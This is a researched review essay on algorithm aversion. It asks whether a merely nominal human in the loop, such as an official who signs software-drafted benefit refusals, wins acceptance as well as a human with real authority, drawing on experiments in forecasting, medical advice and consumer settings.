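# Does nominal human involvement overcome algorithm aversion, or must people hold real authority over the decision?

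## What is the question, and why is it still open?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's decision or forecast to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good. Psychologists and economists have studied it in experiments for more than a decade, at first mostly with simple statistical models and later with real or fictional AI systems. In some of those experiments, the aversion weakens when a human makes the decision and the algorithm only helps. An organisation that wants people to accept its software therefore has a reason to involve a human, whether by giving a member of staff the power to change the result or by adding little more than a person's name to the process.

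Software might read an application for a disability benefit, score it at 41 where the threshold is 50, and draft a refusal for an official to sign. Lawyers and engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person reviews, approves or makes each decision that an algorithm has prepared. The signature suggests to the claimant that someone read the medical evidence and could have decided differently. If the official signs whatever the software drafts, that suggestion is false, and the claimant gets the same refusal as she would with no official involved. But the official now answers for a refusal that she may have had no time to think about. She may also be happier to work with the software because she takes the last step.

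Would the claimant accept the refusal as readily, and would the official use the software as willingly, if the official's signature could never change the decision? Chugunova and Sele (2020) asked a general version of this question near the end of *We and It*, their review of 118 experiments, because the experiments seemed to contradict one another.

### Aversion and appreciation

Simple formulas have a long record of beating human judgement at prediction. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons of the two. In a later meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and behaviour, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) started from this record in *Algorithm Aversion* and asked why people so often choose human judgement anyway.

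In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They forecast how well real past applicants had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from information such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. The researchers split the participants at random into four groups of about ninety. The first group made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each one how far off they were, the second saw the model's 15 forecasts and its errors, the third did both, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then made one choice for all ten further applicants about whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus, with each forecast within five percentiles of the truth paying one dollar.

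The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' own, missing by about 22 percentiles compared with about 27, and would have earned them an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. This is probably because they had less confidence in it. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

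Participants who chose the model could not change any of its ten forecasts, even one that looked absurd. They may have been reluctant to choose it because they distrusted the model or because they did not want to hand over the decision, and the study's design does not separate these explanations. But in another of the studies, where the alternative to the model was a different participant's forecasts, seeing the model err still made people less willing to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgement cannot be the full explanation.

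Strictly speaking, preferring a human counts as algorithm aversion only when there is evidence that the algorithm performs at least as well. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. Such a preference is not necessarily a mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite pattern and named it algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Their participants estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph, or forecast the popularity of songs, and followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. Researchers asked to predict the results expected the reverse. The preference weakened when people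 had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they were experts.

### How common aversion is now

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that aversion is modest on average and depends heavily on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer research. The average effect is d = −0.21, meaning that people responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. This effect is small by the usual conventions, approaches zero in the most recent years, and shrinks as experiments come closer to real conditions.

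*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 people and groups the results by context. People prefer AI where it seems more capable than humans and the task seems to need no personal treatment (d = 0.27). In all other contexts they prefer humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's summary, coders rated each context on these two points, so the split reflects the coders' judgement of how people see each task. Predicting a product's sales is a typical context in which people prefer AI. A disability claim that depends on one person's medical history probably belongs with the contexts where people prefer a human.

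Some recent experiments find no aversion. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) recruited 349 people in the UK in March 2025 and showed each of them the same five answers to economics questions. Antoniou told some participants that economists had written the answers, told others that AI chatbots had, and gave the rest no source. Participants earned 50 pence each time they judged correctly whether an answer was right. They did not favour the economists, either on questions with a clear mathematical answer or on questions that called for judgement. The results for the mathematical questions also passed an equivalence test, but the test treated a gap of up to 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to +5 as negligible, so it does not rule out a mild aversion.

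Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, go further and argue that the standard experiment exaggerates the problem. In the design that Dietvorst and colleagues made popular, people first make their own forecast and then decide whether to abandon it. They have put effort into that forecast and know much more about how they reached it than about how the algorithm reached its own. This would put any rival forecast at a disadvantage, including a human one. Kotzian and colleagues therefore removed the participant's own forecast from the comparison. They asked 138 practitioners, a little over half of them from sales or management accounting, to act as a division's head of finance and report a sales forecast to top management. Each had two forecasts to work from. One, for growth of 4.2%, always came from a human accountant. The other, for 5.9%, came from either a second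 accountant or a fictional AI.

If people discounted the AI, their reports should have been closer to 4.2% when the second forecast came from the AI. When both sources had equally good records, the average report was 4.66% with the AI and 4.70% with the second accountant. When the second source had the better record, the averages were 4.71% with the AI and 4.88% with the accountant. None of these differences was statistically significant. But each group had only about 35 people, and most averages had a confidence interval of roughly a third of a percentage point either side, so the result is better evidence against a strong aversion than against a weak one. Kotzian and colleagues did find fairly weak evidence of one bias, which was that participants were more likely to notice a superior record when it belonged to a human.

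People can also trust one adviser more than another without acting differently on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They did so after a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, after a chat with another participant, or with no advice. They rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92). Average donations were £25.80 after the chatbot, £28.30 after the human and £30.40 without advice, and chance could account for the differences. So if ratings rise after an organisation adds a human to a process, that is poor evidence that anybody will behave differently.

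In all three experiments, the participants kept control of the decision. Antoniou's participants judged the answers, the practitioners wrote their own forecast, and the donors divided the money themselves. The absence of aversion in these settings is weak evidence of how people react when they have to hand a decision over, or when someone else makes a decision about them.

### Who holds the decision

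Chugunova and Sele base their explanation on this difference. Their review covers work from psychology, economics, medicine, computer science and aeronautics, and they sort the experiments on automated decisions by who has the main authority: the human, the machine, or both together. Aversion appears mostly where the machine has the main authority, because the participant must choose either a human or an algorithm to decide. Where a human decides and the machine advises, aversion tends to fade, and people sometimes prefer the machine's advice to a person's. Advice carries the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. In one of the review's examples, professional readers of mammograms missed cancers that their detection software had failed to mark.

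Their hypothesis is that people dislike giving up a decision entirely but welcome a machine's advice as long as they "retain (or feel that they retain) the ultimate authority". The words in brackets mean that the hypothesis covers both an official who can overturn a score and one who believes she can when the system in fact ignores her corrections. An organisation would find it much easier to give people the feeling of authority than real authority.

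Their open question follows from this and has two parts. First, is "nominative" human involvement enough to avoid algorithm aversion, or must the human keep "real determinative capacity"? Second, if nominal involvement is enough, would it be ethically or legally defensible to mislead people into thinking that they remain involved? Experiments can address the first question, but even a clear result would not settle the second, which in a sense becomes pressing only if nominal involvement is enough.

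Chugunova and Sele wrote that the hypothesis rested on relatively few studies and some side results of others, and that studies designed to investigate the distribution of authority were still lacking. This is a serious limitation because the experiments that find aversion differ in several ways from those that find appreciation. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and mostly compared it with themselves, while Logg's had no information about its performance and mostly compared it with another person. When Logg and colleagues repeated one of Dietvorst's tasks, a forecast of airline passenger numbers, people who chose between the algorithm and themselves leaned towards themselves, apparently out of overconfidence, and people who chose between the algorithm and another person leaned towards the algorithm. This difference can be explained without a theory of authority.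 The kind of task also varies, which matters because people object more to algorithms in moral and social matters than in analytical ones.

The studies also do not divide neatly by how much authority people hand over. Chugunova and Sele note an exception, an experiment in which people gave more weight to investment advice from a human than from a statistical forecast. They also list among the cases of aversion a study in which people preferred jokes recommended by a human. Taking a recommendation for a joke hands over very little authority, so something else must explain that preference, perhaps a belief that computers are not funny. Authority may well be one cause of the split between aversion and appreciation, but the review does not show that it is the main one.

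The journal version of the review, *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022), covers 138 studies, up from 118. Its abstract adds the qualification that an automated agent's design may affect how emotionally and socially people respond to it. Both versions conclude that people seem willing to rely on algorithmic support, even too much, but averse to ceding the decision fully. Chugunova and Sele later ran an experiment on what happens when users may adjust an algorithm's recommendation.

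### Degrees of authority and kinds of people

Part of the difficulty is that "human involvement" covers very different amounts of power. At the lowest level, an official in the benefit office only appears to be involved, because the software prints her name under the refusal or she clicks to release a letter she cannot alter. Formal authority is the right under the rules to change an outcome, whether or not anyone uses it. The official may be allowed to overturn the score, but if she has ninety seconds for each file and her manager queries every departure from the software, she may not use that right for years. Determinative authority is the power to change the outcome of a particular claim, held by someone able and willing to use it. That requires time, access to the evidence and enough knowledge to disagree with the score.

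Human involvement is nominal if a person only appears to take part in the decision, or has formal authority that never changes the outcome in practice. An outsider can find it hard to tell nominal involvement from determinative authority. Even a conscientious official will seldom overturn the decisions of accurate software, so a low number of corrections does not prove that her involvement is nominal.

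The people concerned also stand in different positions. A user, like Dietvorst's forecasters, chooses whether to rely on an algorithm for her own task, and she stands to lose control over it. A decision subject, such as the claimant, is the person the decision is about. The claimant never had authority over the decision, so for her the issue is whether another human has it. An onlooker judges the arrangement from outside. In one line of experiments in the review, for example, participants in this position thought less of doctors who delegated decisions to automated support, but not of doctors who consulted colleagues.

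Findings about one of these groups do not automatically apply to another. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but found no significant difference between human and AI advice when they only evaluate the content as bystanders. Chugunova and Sele's wording does not distinguish between these positions. Their question about misleading people concerns people who think that "they" remain involved, which fits the official much better than the claimant.

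The remaining distinction is between the human's real role and the role other people believe the human has. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) present it as a two-by-two table in *Strange Loops*. They count a human as in the loop only if a machine first sorts the cases and a human then has meaningful influence over particular ones. They do not count the people who designed or trained the software. The examples below come from their paper.

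| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging technology | Skeuomorphic humanity: a home care robot seems human to the patients it looks after |
| No human appears to be in the loop | Faux automation: a mobile robot seems to steer itself, but a remote human drives it | Full automation: a lottery allocates something important with no human judgement |

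Designers call a feature "skeuomorphic" when it imitates an older form without its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues expect a good deal of skeuomorphic humanity. They think companies and state agencies will respond to algorithm aversion by giving their systems the appearance of human involvement, because the absence of humans alienates some users and these organisations want their systems adopted. They also use the table to make an ethical argument about what people lose when appearance and reality differ.

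The benefit claim can fall into any of the four cells. If the official weighs the evidence and signs, it is manifest humanity. If the software adds her name automatically, it is skeuomorphic humanity. If the letter is worded as an automated decision but a clerk chose the outcome, it is faux automation, and if no clerk was involved, it is full automation. An official who has the right to overturn scores but never does so is harder to place. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede that their table flattens such differences of degree, but they define human involvement as meaningful influence, which puts her nearer to the right-hand column. They cite guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018, which similarly call for oversight by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

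Sometimes the person in the loop is also the person at risk. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the pilots seemed to be in control of the plane but tried and failed to override its software.

The first part of Chugunova and Sele's question compares the two cells in the top row of the table. A human appears to be in the loop in both, and only the human's actual power differs. This comparison is awkward to test because a claimant who cannot tell a considered signature from an automatic one will respond to both letters in the same way, at least until the decisions themselves start to differ. The extent of the official's power can affect her response only if she learns of it or suspects it. An experimenter therefore has to decide how much to tell participants about what the human can do, and those who are told only that "a human is involved"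 will fill in the rest for themselves. Users, unlike claimants, can find out how much power they have by trying to change the result.

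## Do people accept an algorithm more readily when it only advises a human?

Part of the evidence behind Chugunova and Sele's hypothesis comes from vignettes, which are short written scenarios that participants judge. A researcher can keep the patient, the illness and the software the same and change only the software's stated role. One group reads that a computer decides whether to operate, and another reads that the computer makes a recommendation and a doctor decides. The second version uses advisory framing, which describes the algorithm as supporting a human's decision instead of making it.

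People usually accept an algorithm more readily when it only advises a human. That result compares a doctor who uses an algorithm with an algorithm on its own, but a patient may care more about how that doctor compares with one who doesn't use an algorithm. Findings on this second comparison conflict. In some experiments, people favor the doctor who uses the algorithm. In others, they trust her advice less than an unaided doctor's, and no more than the algorithm's alone.

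### From deciding to advising

Promberger and Baron (2006), in *Do patients trust computers?*, asked people to imagine medical situations and decide in each whether to have an operation. Participants were more likely to follow a recommendation from a physician than one from a computer program, even though the program was only advising them. Responsibility may be part of the reason, since participants said they would feel less responsible when following a recommendation than when deciding against it, and a physician's recommendation did reduce their feeling of responsibility. Chugunova and Sele count this work as support for advisory framing because people, though still averse to the computer when it recommended, were less averse than when it decided.

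In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked participants about Jason, a child who has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed for life. Surgery could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants thought it less permissible for a fictional computer system, HealthComp, to decide on the surgery than for a Dr Jones, even when they read that the surgery had succeeded (2.71 compared with 3.43 on a five-point scale). In a further study, the researchers asked 100 people who should make the decision. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 wanted Dr Jones to decide after a recommendation from HealthComp.

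A clear majority chose the advised doctor, but Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive. They asked a small sample one question, and the doctor decides in two of the three options. Since 96 of the 100 people picked one of those two, the study is good evidence that people want a doctor to decide and weaker evidence that they welcome the computer's help. Nearly a third did not want the computer involved even as an adviser.

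Performance also mattered. Bigman and Gray asked another 201 people to choose between Dr Jones and HealthComp, with no combined option. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. So most of them were willing to let a computer decide alone about a dangerous operation on a child if it was clearly better at the job.

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found across a series of experiments that people resist care from an AI provider. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is unusual about the individual patient. In their Study 9, the resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The news site HealthExec quotes the researchers as saying that this human "remains in charge of making the critical medical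 decision".

The resistance also disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's own care as personalised, which makes it harder to attribute the result of Study 9 to the doctor's authority. Participants may have wanted the doctor involved because she would notice what was special about them. If so, her authority mattered mainly because it let her act on what she noticed.

Researchers also disagree about how much resistance there was to remove. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the other experiments, in which participants compared two providers for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker implant. Participants rated their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When that provider was an AI with a better record than the human, the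 average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97, so participants on average preferred the AI.

Longoni and colleagues had counted this as resistance because participants favoured a superior human even more strongly. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that the resistance holds "all else equal" and is one of several attributes that people weigh. On this reading, putting a doctor in charge removes one of the AI's disadvantages, but a good enough record can outweigh that disadvantage with no doctor involved.

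The consumer experiments are even more favourable to combining human and algorithm. Palmeira and Spassova (2015), in *Consumer reactions to professionals who use decision aids*, ran three online experiments about professionals who based recommendations on their expertise, a decision aid, or both. People reacted badly only when the aid replaced the professional's judgement. Those who could compare using both directly with using expertise alone preferred both. Longoni and Cian (2020), in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them*, found that an AI assisting a human recommender did as well as a human alone.

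### When the computer counts against the doctor

Palmeira and Spassova contrasted their result with earlier research, which had found that people think less of professionals who use decision aids. In experiments from 2007, researchers described doctors who did or did not use software that gives advice about diagnosis or treatment. The participants, who included 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room and 131 medical students, always rated the doctor who used no software highest in diagnostic ability.

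Some of those medical students read about a doctor who departed from the software's recommendation, treating the patient either more or less aggressively. They still rated this doctor's diagnostic ability below that of a doctor with no software, so having real authority and visibly using it did not prevent the loss of esteem.

The psychologist Victoria Shaffer and her colleagues tested one explanation, that patients think less of a doctor who needs help from anyone, by including doctors who consulted other doctors. According to ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), participants rated doctors more positively when they decided alone or after talking to colleagues than when they used an electronic aid. Shaffer told American Medical News (2013) that people had no problem with a doctor who did not know the answer, and that "it was just the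 computerized piece that bothered them". She was not sure why, but suggested that the computer might intrude on the relationship between patient and doctor because the doctor's attention seems to be elsewhere.

Participants objected to a computer's advice but not to a colleague's, even though the doctor made the decision in both cases. This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly care about who makes the decision.

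In another vignette experiment that Chugunova and Sele describe, observers judged a doctor's incorrect decisions less harshly when the doctor had used an automated aid, but they also gave the doctor less credit for correct ones. They may have seen the decisions as partly the machine's, even though the doctor had made them.

### The same advice under three labels

Most of these older experiments described simple decision aids or fictional computers. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, used text from a language model and compared advice attributed to a doctor and an AI together with advice attributed to either alone. Participants all read the same four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. A third were told that a doctor had written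 the replies, a third that an AI-supported chatbot had, and a third that the replies came from a doctor and an AI together. In the second of two experiments, the combined label described a chatbot whose replies a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented.

The combined label was the true one, because the researchers had generated the replies with ChatGPT 3.5, edited and expanded them, and had a physician check them for accuracy.

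In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies on seven-point scales. They found the advice more reliable under the doctor's label than under the AI label (d = 0.28) or the combined label (d = 0.29), and more empathetic by almost the same margins. Ratings under the AI label and the combined label did not differ significantly on either measure. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so participants were not simply marking down every aspect of a reply that mentioned AI.

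The second experiment repeated this with 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The pattern was the same, and participants were also less willing to follow the advice if AI had played any part in it (d of at least 0.31). These effects are small. With samples of this size, the researchers could have missed a very slight benefit from the doctor's supervision, but they can rule out a large one.

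At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the fictitious platform. About 19% of those who had read the doctor's label did so, as did 19% of those with the AI label and 23% of those with the combined label. Neither label that mentioned AI differed significantly from the doctor's. Saving a link is a much smaller commitment than taking medical advice, so this does not show that people would follow the AI, but they were still curious about it despite their lower ratings.

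A doctor's involvement removes resistance to the AI in Longoni and colleagues' Study 9 but has no effect in Reis and colleagues' second experiment. The order of the roles may partly explain the difference. In Study 9, the doctor makes the decision with support from the AI. In the second experiment's combined label, the chatbot produces the advice and the doctor then revises it. A reader could reasonably see the former as a doctor's work and the latter as a machine's work checked by a doctor.

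NYU Stern's summary of Study 9 obscures this difference by describing an automated provider with additional input from a physician, whereas the paper's abstract describes an AI that supports a human's decision. If it matters whether the human or the AI has the main role, it also matters for the disability claim, because software that drafts a refusal for an official to sign is much closer to the chatbot with a supervising doctor than to the doctor with an advisory AI.

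### Later experiments

Work published since 2024 mostly agrees with Reis and colleagues. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, tested 249 undergraduates in China in November 2023. Each read an online consultation about symptoms of either AIDS or heart disease, conducted by an autonomous AI, an AI with human involvement or a human physician. For each disease, all three gave the same diagnosis and treatment options. On a seven-point scale, students rated the credibility of the physician at 4.85, the AI with human involvement at 4.56 and the autonomous AI at 4.55. They were also more inclined to accept and follow the physician's advice (4.78, compared with 4.39 and 4.34). Adding a human to the AI again made no significant difference.

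The human may have added little to the AI's credibility because the students hardly registered that a human was involved. As a check on whether they had noticed the manipulation, the students rated how autonomous the source was, on a scale where lower scores evidently meant more autonomous. The averages were 2.71 for the autonomous AI, 3.20 for the AI with human involvement and 5.52 for the physician, so the students saw the AI with human involvement as almost as autonomous as the AI without it.

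In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) studied how people judge the doctor rather than the advice. In January 2025 they showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. One version didn't mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. In all three AI versions, participants rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment. On a five-point scale, willingness was 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 for administrative AI, 3.16 for diagnostic AI and 3.15 for AI used in treatment.

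The administrative version is the most informative because software that handles a doctor's paperwork takes no medical decisions away from her, so participants cannot have been reacting only to a loss of human authority. The three AI versions did not differ significantly on any measure. But the comparison advertisement did not mention any other kind of tool, so some of the effect may come from how odd it seems for a doctor to advertise her software.

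Things other than the label also affect people's judgement. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment from June 2026, participants found advice modestly more credible when it came from a licensed nurse than from either of two AI sources, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. Guo and Chen found that explaining the diagnosis raised the source's credibility from 4.20 to 5.12, an increase about three times the gap between the physician and the AI. Every student read the unexplained version before the longer, explained one, which may have exaggerated the increase, but the explanation helped all three sources. An organisation may gain more trust in a decision by explaining it than by adding a human's name.

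### Side by side or one at a time

Some patients prefer a doctor assisted by AI to a doctor alone. HCPLive's *Dermatologists, Patients Divided on Augmented Intelligence for Melanoma Screening* describes a survey of people who underwent skin cancer screening. They rated how safe they felt with each kind of examination from 0 to 10. A dermatologist assisted by AI scored 9.5, a dermatologist alone 9.1 and AI alone 7.7. About 83% preferred the assisted examination to either of the others.

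The table below sets this survey beside the experiments that included all three arrangements, along with what each participant had in front of them.

| Source and setting | What each participant judged | Human with algorithm, compared with human alone | Human with algorithm, compared with algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, risky surgery | All three options | Preferred (64 people to 32) | Preferred (64 people to 4) |
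| HCPLive, skin cancer screening | All three options | Felt slightly safer (9.5 to 9.1) | Felt much safer (9.5 to 7.7) |
| Palmeira and Spassova, professional recommendations | One option or several, depending on the experiment | No worse, and preferred in a direct comparison | Better |
| Reis and colleagues (2024), online medical advice | One label only | Less reliable and less empathetic | No significant difference |
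| Guo and Chen, online diagnosis | One source only | Less credible and less persuasive | No significant difference |

The combination of doctor and computer does best when people compare the options directly. Someone who sees all three at once can tell that a doctor with a computer offers everything the doctor alone does, plus extra information. Someone who sees only the combination can compare it only with her idea of what doctors normally do, so the computer may look like a sign that this doctor is less able or less attentive. Bigman and Gray similarly suggest that many people chose the more accurate HealthComp because a direct choice makes a difference in expertise easier to see.

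This pattern comes from only five pieces of research, which also differ in other ways. The skin cancer patients, for example, were judging a service they had come to a clinic for, while the students were reading text on a page. If the pattern is real, it affects which results an organisation should rely on. When a survey asks the public to choose between a human, an algorithm and a combination, people will probably favour the combination. But the benefit claimant never makes that choice. She receives one letter, produced in one way, so her position is closer to that of the participants who saw a single label.

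### A doctor with real power, on paper

In the scenarios where people accept an algorithm more readily as an adviser, the human has real authority over the decision. Dr Jones hears HealthComp's recommendation and then decides himself, and the provider in Study 9 remains in charge. Participants cannot check whether the human has this authority, so the experiments measure how people respond when they believe a human has it.

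Advisory framing also changes several things at once. When a doctor decides with a computer's advice, the scenario adds a person, her medical training, a second opinion and someone to hold responsible, as well as the doctor's authority over the decision. Any of these could explain why people object less than when the computer decides alone.

To isolate the effect of authority, a researcher would need to include a doctor who has no power over the decision. For example, HealthComp might decide on Jason's surgery while Dr Jones signs the form, with no right to refuse. If people accepted this as readily as they accept a doctor advised by HealthComp, his name and presence would be enough. If they objected as strongly as they do to HealthComp deciding alone, that would be good evidence that they care about his power over the outcome. None of the experiments above included a human who participants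 knew had no real authority, so the first part of Chugunova and Sele's question remains open.

The test would also have to use a setting in which people are more accepting when a human has real authority. In Reis and colleagues' 2024 experiments, people rated the advice no better when a doctor could revise it than when it came from the chatbot alone, so there was no benefit to lose by taking away the doctor's authority.

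Participants in that result may not have cared that a doctor had the power to change the advice, or they may have doubted that she used it. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers told participants who had read the combined label that a doctor reviewed all the platform's replies, which "may be supplemented or revised if necessary". Someone who has seen a busy clinic could easily picture a doctor who skims each reply and approves it. The researchers excluded 137 participants from the second experiment who did not remember the label, but those who remembered that a doctor revised the advice may still have doubted that she gave it much thought.

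Reis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on public services in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when explicitly assured that humans would still make the decision. That comes closer to varying only the human's authority, although people who weren't given this assurance could still have assumed that the human was in charge.

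## How much control must users keep before they will rely on an algorithm?

An experimenter can set exactly how far users may change an algorithm's result and then see whether they choose to rely on it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran three such experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in a journal in 2018). Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect statistical model when they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could adjust them by a lot or a little. This suggests that an organisation needs to give users very little authority, though it does not show that it can give them none.

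### The forecasting task

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile scores of 20 real American high school students on a standardised maths test. The participants and a statistical model based their forecasts on the same nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their official forecasts missed by no more than 5 percentiles on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, so an average miss of 17.5 percentiles earned $2.

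Before starting, most participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count towards their bonus for all 20 students. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts completely. A fourth group did not make this choice. They saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

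On average, people who could make limited changes to the forecasts changed them less than they were allowed to. Those who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by an average of 4.7. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who could overrule ten forecasts overruled 8.5 on average, and only 39% overruled all ten.

The three groups with some control made more accurate forecasts and earned more than the group with none because they relied on the model more. Their adjustments don't explain the gain, since people often make a forecast worse when they adjust it. People who rejected the model were much more likely to miss by a wide margin and earn nothing.

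### From ten percentiles to two

A limit of 10 percentiles is fairly generous for a model that misses by 17.5, so Dietvorst and colleagues also tested tighter limits in their second experiment. They gave the same task to 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with a bonus of up to 50 cents. When people could not adjust the model, 47% chose it. When they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% did, as did 71% with a limit of 5 percentiles and 68% with a limit of 2.

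Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control. But with about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of roughly ten percentage points between the widest and tightest limits. The amount of control may therefore matter somewhat, though going from no control to a little probably matters much more than going from a little to five times as much.

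Participants who could move each forecast by at most 2 percentiles had very little power. The bonus fell by 10 cents for each 5 percentiles of average error, so moving all 20 forecasts by the full 2 percentiles could change a participant's bonus by 10 cents at most. Participants with this limit moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average. Their power was still real, because within the limit they had the final say over each forecast. The number they entered became the official forecast and could raise or lower their bonus.

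People in the comparison group knew that they could not change anything. The experiment therefore compares a little authority with an open lack of it, and does not test a control that seems to work but has no effect. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no limit below 2 percentiles, and that fewer people might have chosen the model with a limit of 1.

It is also unclear why so little control has such a large effect. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to value the chance to correct the model's mistakes, but this explains the result poorly because a 2-percentile adjustment barely reduces an average error of 17.5 percentiles. People may simply like contributing to a forecast that counts as theirs, or they may want to see what they are agreeing to. In the first experiment, people who could adjust the model saw each of its forecasts as they worked, but those who chose the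 unchangeable model did not.

People are more willing to use a forecast they can adjust, whether it comes from an algorithm or another person. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the model's from 46% to 69%. These similar increases suggest that adjustment mainly overcomes a general reluctance to be bound by someone else's forecast, rather than a special dislike of algorithms.

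### After people have used the model

In both of these experiments, people chose before they had used the model. This is a serious limitation, because the same researchers had earlier shown that people lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. Their third experiment, with 818 people, therefore had two rounds. In the first, the researchers assigned each person to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. Participants made ten forecasts, rated the method and learned how far off they had been. They then chose a method for the ten forecasts in the second round.

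People who could adjust the model were more satisfied than people who could not, and those limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom. This time, the people who could change nothing saw each of the model's forecasts, but that did not make up for their lack of control.

Having some control also seems to make people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Feedback may explain part of this gap, because people who had only watched the model had made no forecasts of their own and so had not learned how inaccurate theirs would have been.

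People forecast more accurately when their adjustments to the model were limited. In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who used it unchanged missed by 18.2, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who adjusted it freely missed by 20.3, and people who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own method in this round, so the groups may also have differed in skill. But the limit also helps directly, because it keeps people close to a forecast that is usually better than their own.

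### Share prices and bicycles

Two research groups in Germany have since tested the idea on other tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021), Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues asked 157 students in Wolfsburg to forecast a fictional share price over ten periods. Four known factors and a random element determined the price, which averaged €100, and an algorithm made the best possible use of the known factors. The algorithm was chosen over their own forecasts by 44% of students when they could not influence it, and by 69% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to €5. Their adjustments averaged only €2.11.

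*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple statistical model with a machine-learning model that forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and the model's forecasts were off by about 80. The 280 participants, recruited online, knew the time, the type of day and the weather. About 51% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 74% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles.

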